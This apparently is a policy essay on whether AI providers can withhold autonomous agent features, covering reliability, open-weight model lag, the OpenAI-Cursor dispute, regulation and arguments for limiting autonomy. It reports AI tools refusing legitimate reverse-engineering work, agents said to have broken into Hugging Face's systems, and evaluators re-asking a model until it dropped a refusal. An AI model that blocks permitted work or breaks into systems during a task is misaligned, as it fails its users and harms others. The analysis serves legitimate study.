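It is difficult for a provider to withhold a coding agent by removing the training behind it, because that would also ruin its coding assistant. When a developer asks for a bug fix, the model searches the files, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. It does the same work whether the developer approves every edit or leaves it to run unattended.

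Models also apply skills beyond the tasks used to teach them. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use computers with a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the model learned to operate other software. A provider that leaves long unattended tasks out of training might still find that the model has learned much of what they require from shorter, supervised ones.

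But a provider could make the model slightly less reliable, which would hurt unattended work more than supervised work. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins an unattended run. It would complete 37% of 100-step tasks. At 98% per step, it would complete only 13%, a drop of nearly two-thirds. A person checking each step could still finish the task, but would have to correct about two mistakes per hundred steps instead of one.

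Customers could recover much of this with automatic checks. If tests or a second model caught half the mistakes and the agent then corrected them, a 98% model would perform like a 99% one. This suits coding agents because programs come with tests. It is harder to check automatically whether an email has the right tone or a hotel is suitable for a client. Developers who use the model as an assistant would also notice the extra mistakes and have good reason to prefer a more reliable competitor.

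Training the model to ask more questions would do little to restrict autonomous use, because a builder's software could answer them automatically, as in the travel app. A provider could instead train the model's long-task skills mainly in a harness of its own that requires approval, and the model might then work worse in other harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that Anthropic hasn't tied Claude to Claude Code this way, at least for coding. Customers could also imitate the harness's prompts and tool formats, because the model has to receive them to use them.

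Visual targeting is the best candidate to withhold. In SeeAct's most successful test, a person did the clicking, so a model without accurate targeting could still guide someone through an unfamiliar program, but an unattended agent has nobody to click for it. The restriction would mostly affect autonomous work in desktop software and on poorly structured websites, unless the customer added a separate open-weight model to find the buttons. It would also harm some people who use the model at human pace, especially those who can't easily use a mouse and want to direct the computer by voice.

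### How to measure the loss

No published study compares a model with and without agent training while letting customers rebuild the missing features. A provider could do this with two versions of the same model, only one of them trained on long unattended tasks and computer use. An independent software team would get two weeks to build the best replacement it could for each withheld feature, with its hours and costs recorded.

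The experiment would test each version with the provider's full product, with the feature removed, and with the team's replacement. People would direct the work step by step in one set of runs and leave the agent alone in another. The tasks should include coding, websites and desktop software, with short and long examples of each. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a useful list of what to hold fixed when changing the harness, including the tasks, the exact model, the context window and the deadline.

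Each condition needs at least one rerun. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time, whereas 45 tasks are enough to detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, three conditions and one rerun, the human-paced part would take 2,670 sessions for each version of the model, or 890 hours of people's time at 20 minutes a session. Nobody should do the same task twice, because they would remember the answer.

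Let F be the success rate with the full product, W the rate with the feature removed, and R the rate after the team rebuilds it. Rebuilding recovers (R − W) / (F − W) of the loss. If unattended success falls from 80% to 40% and rebuilding brings it back to 70%, the team has recovered 75% of the loss. Removing the feature eliminated half of the successful unattended tasks (g = 0.5), and one-eighth remain lost after rebuilding. If human-paced success ends at 87% instead of 90%, a is about 0.03 and the net shift is roughly +0.09.

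Success rates are only a proxy for whether companies would use an agent. A travel company might accept an agent that fails three times in ten if staff can fix the bookings later, while a hospital would probably switch it off. Researchers running the experiment should therefore also ask participating companies which agents they would keep running and at what cost. Outside researchers could already test the effect of losing interfaces and hosting, but only a provider can supply the version of the model without the training.

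## Does a restriction hold when rivals and open models offer the same thing?

A customer who can't rebuild a withheld feature can switch to another company's model. This is often easier than rebuilding, because competing providers sell similar agent features and many products let users choose a model from a menu. If every leading company withdrew the feature, customers could still use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. How long a restriction holds depends largely on how far these alternatives lag behind the restricted model.

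### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

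Under this lenient test, an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By those scores, Kimi was at least five months behind at release, though its uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 also included the scores of newer closed models.

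The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones. It also notes that closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. But it also warns that private testers may use outside hosting companies, whose copies of an open model may perform worse than the original.

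### The lag on long tasks and computer use

Models with similar general scores can differ in how well they do agent work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares short security tasks with long ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. Each model had five attempts at each task.

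In the longer test, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest models for cyber work. The lag therefore seems longer for sustained, unattended tasks. The evidence is weaker than for the short tasks because there were few simulated networks, and a model that stalls may lack either security skill or the ability to keep following a plan.

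AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the lag grew.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if the best models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older, on an index that includes command-line tasks. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker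 than the strongest closed US models.

None of these estimates covers computer use separately. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Finding a button in a screenshot is a different skill, so the lag for desktop agents could be shorter or longer. For long tasks, a lag of six or seven months is a reasonable working estimate.

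Customers who accept the older level of ability can save a lot of money. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices.

### One provider's restriction over time

Open-weight models can already do roughly what closed models did six or seven months earlier. If a provider withdrew a feature, the company that books travel for 300 employees would lose little as long as its agent already worked well on last year's models. A company whose task became possible only last month would have to find another closed provider or wait for open models to catch up.

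Suppose customers across the market run 1,000 autonomous tasks and 1,000 human-paced ones each month. One provider withdraws its agent features, which stops 300 of the autonomous tasks (g = 0.3) and permanently stops 30 of the human-paced ones (a = 0.03).

| Time since the restriction | How customers adapt | Share of lost use recovered (s) | Autonomous tasks still lost each month | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
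| First week | They have had no time to adapt | 0% | 300 | +0.27 |
| Rest of the first three months | Users of products with a model menu choose a rival | 40% | 180 | +0.15 |
| Months four to seven | Other customers finish moving to a rival | 80% | 60 | +0.03 |
| After month seven | Open-weight models reach the restricted model's level | 95% | 15 | −0.015 |

Over the first seven months, the restriction would cut autonomous tasks by about 810 out of 7,000 (12%) and human-paced tasks by 210 (3%). After that, it would reduce human-paced use slightly more than autonomous use, so the provider would have little reason to keep it.

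If all the closed providers imposed the same restriction, customers who needed the newest abilities would have no rival to switch to for the first few months, until open-weight models caught up. Governments could lengthen the wait by also restricting the cloud companies that host open-weight models, but probably not by much. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, without a cloud host, matched the best models' performance within a year.

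The delay's value depends on whether people use it to prepare. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. If a browser developer had seen a closed model do this six months earlier, it could have used the time to speed up its delivery of fixes. Delaying a low-risk feature, such as automated meeting reminders, by six months would protect hardly anyone.

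### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor

OpenAI came close to cutting off a large customer, Cursor, in 2026. Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. In June, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the last day.

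OpenAI said Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It also wanted to be sure that customers used its forthcoming Astra model properly. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, but said it wouldn't supply new models to Cursor during that period.

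Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that developers could get around the cutoff by installing OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor, paying OpenAI directly with their own API key, or choosing another model. A developer's own key would work for chat and agent requests in the editor, but not for background agents, cloud agents, automations or Cursor's autocomplete. Apart from autocomplete, using their own key would have preserved human-paced use better than autonomous use, though nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that it intended this. Developers who switched models could still use Claude or one of Cursor's own.

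Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had reason to play down the loss. But if his figure is right, even a complete cutoff would have affected only a small part of what people did in Cursor, and many users would have switched to another model within minutes.

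The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes the GPT-6 models and stronger protections governing how customers use the models and their outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms.

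OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before selling shares to the public. The new protections may also have resolved OpenAI's original concern, but outsiders can't tell without their details.

OpenAI's refusal to supply new models probably took effect for a while. GPT-6 Astra reached the API on 3 September, so if OpenAI kept to its August statement, Cursor couldn't offer the model under its contract for about three months. The restriction applied to one company, whether or not its users supervised their agents. It shows that a provider can refuse a large customer, but it is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a restriction on autonomy.

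*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the consultancy IDC, argues that the decision turned access to models into a way to compete and would push companies to tie models more closely to harnesses. If a provider kept agent features for its own products and cited safety, its rivals would suspect a commercial motive there too. The provider could answer that suspicion by applying the same limits to its own agents.

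### A security consultant's gas monitor

A security specialist, unlike Cursor's users, may find that several commercial models impose similar limits. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes complaints from people who use AI to reverse-engineer the software in their own devices. One of them, Matt Brown, principal consultant at Brown Fine Security, said overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. He used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in an internet-connected gas monitor on his propane tank.

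Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, said that Codex doesn't prohibit reverse engineering, that the blocks were largely accidental and that OpenAI was fixing them. Even an accidental block can lead a customer to buy hardware and learn another model, and that customer may not come back once the block is fixed.

When customers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can monitor their use, suspend them or withdraw the model. They can also undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short security task, AISI repeated the request until it complied. If a restriction drives honest security researchers to open-weight models, the provider therefore also loses information about how people use its own models.

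Brown is only one person, and he has unusual skills. IBTimes UK notes that local models need suitable hardware, technical knowledge and extra configuration. The people best able to leave a restricted provider include skilled defenders and the skilled attackers whose autonomous use a provider would most want to stop.

### The money in agents

A provider that withholds agents also gives up a large market. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, about 2% of its own market value of $2.64 trillion at the time. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex and others. The deal shows how much one company would give up to have a competitive agent, but the price doesn't directly measure the value of autonomy, because SpaceX paid in shares and also acquired Cursor's staff, customers and brand.

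Agents also increase token sales. At the token prices given earlier, a customer who moves from a ten-question chat to a 100-step agent task spends about 33 times as much, even with caching. Profit may not grow as fast, because the provider needs more computing capacity. The provider might even lose money under a flat subscription, as Anthropic's dispute over OpenClaw showed.

Investors may add to the pressure. Malik writes in *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and that OpenAI will probably do so in 2027. A listed company can still hold back a product, but it has to explain the lost sales to shareholders while competitors report growth. Companies sometimes hold products back despite commercial pressure, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

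### The case for withholding autonomy

Some researchers argue that developers should withhold autonomy despite these pressures. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposes that developers let people use a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them the model itself. The developer can then allow safe uses, block dangerous ones and change the rules as it learns more. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions depend on this arrangement. It works less well when people can download a similar model, because they can then avoid the developer's rules.

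*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. It ranks agents from programs that only process text to systems that write and run their own code without fixed constraints. It opposes building the last kind and favours agents that leave people some control. One of its examples is from 1980, when computers falsely reported that Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other sources.

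The example supports human review of irreversible decisions but is less convincing as an argument against all unattended work, since an agent that sorts files overnight can't start a war. Mitchell and colleagues reply in effect that a system able to write and run any code isn't limited to sorting files. Their argument is strong when the agent has broad access to the internet or a company's systems, but much weaker when it works in a sandbox with no connection and a person checks the result.

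*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a system called Scientist AI, which would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research or as a check on other companies' agents. Before an agent bought a ticket or ran a command, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

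A builder could still try to turn Scientist AI into an agent. The ten-line loop would query it for the action most likely to get the cheapest ticket, carry out that action and repeat. The agent might be poor because the system would have had no practice at acting, but customers could improve it with a better harness. Competition is less of a problem for the proposal for checking agents. A bank can benefit from such a check without waiting for anyone else to agree, even if every other company sells autonomous agents.

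### Objections to withholding it

Competition is the most practical objection to restricting a feature unilaterally. A provider that acts alone loses customers to companies that may have weaker safeguards, and it can no longer monitor what those customers do. This objection is weaker when the provider has a clear lead, because if only its model can do something dangerous, customers can't get that ability elsewhere for several months. Acting alone therefore makes more sense for a new and dangerous ability than for features that every competitor already sells.

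Restrictions also deny users real benefits. Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, and the balance depends on who gets the strongest agents first. Giving defenders early access keeps some of the benefit, though small organisations may not qualify.

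Withholding also concentrates power in the companies that decide who gets access. When OpenAI announced it was withdrawing from Cursor, Truell said his company had "trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure for our business". OpenAI had a plausible reason to distrust Cursor's new owner, but Cursor also competed with OpenAI's Codex. Approved-customer schemes give providers similar power over individuals. Public criteria and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a few companies would still own the strongest models.

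### What could make a restriction collective?

If several providers privately agreed to withhold a profitable feature, they might break competition law, and one of them could gain by leaving the agreement. A government rule could solve both problems, provided it covered the right companies and features.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Ansari points out that this threshold does not count the computing used when customers run a model as an agent. The threshold may also miss some leading open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro's training used 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is more speculative, is nearly seven times as high.

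The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Developers of designated models must assess and reduce those risks. A company could limit agent features as part of this work, but the Act doesn't require it to withhold computer use, background execution or automatic tool loops.

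US measures have been voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these terms restricts an agent feature, though an auditor could check whether a company keeps to its own limits. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which make some of the leading open-weight models, didn't sign. An earlier voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk didn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

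Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader approach that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. As summarised, the proposal is about how fast models improve and doesn't single out agent features.

Pacing could make a restriction on agents less effective. If the leading closed companies slowed down and the developers of open-weight models did not, open models' lag would shrink from six or seven months towards zero, and customers could replace a withheld feature sooner. To prevent this, Amodei's global step would have to include the open-weight developers, who have a commercial reason to refuse while they are catching up.

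Rules about what people use AI for avoid part of this problem, because they apply whichever model runs the agent. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, require that a person can oversee the system and stop it. A lender couldn't escape this duty by moving from Claude to GLM. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 at the earliest, and regulators will still need to find out whether the people overseeing these systems check anything.

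Banks and websites can also limit an agent's autonomy when it needs their cooperation. A bank could require a customer's fingerprint for payments above £50, so the £64 train ticket would need a person's approval even if the travel app ran an open-weight model on its own server. The builder couldn't fake that approval with one line of code. This would reduce unattended purchases without affecting someone who already confirms each one. It wouldn't stop an agent that writes malicious software on its owner's machine, because that work needs no one else's approval.
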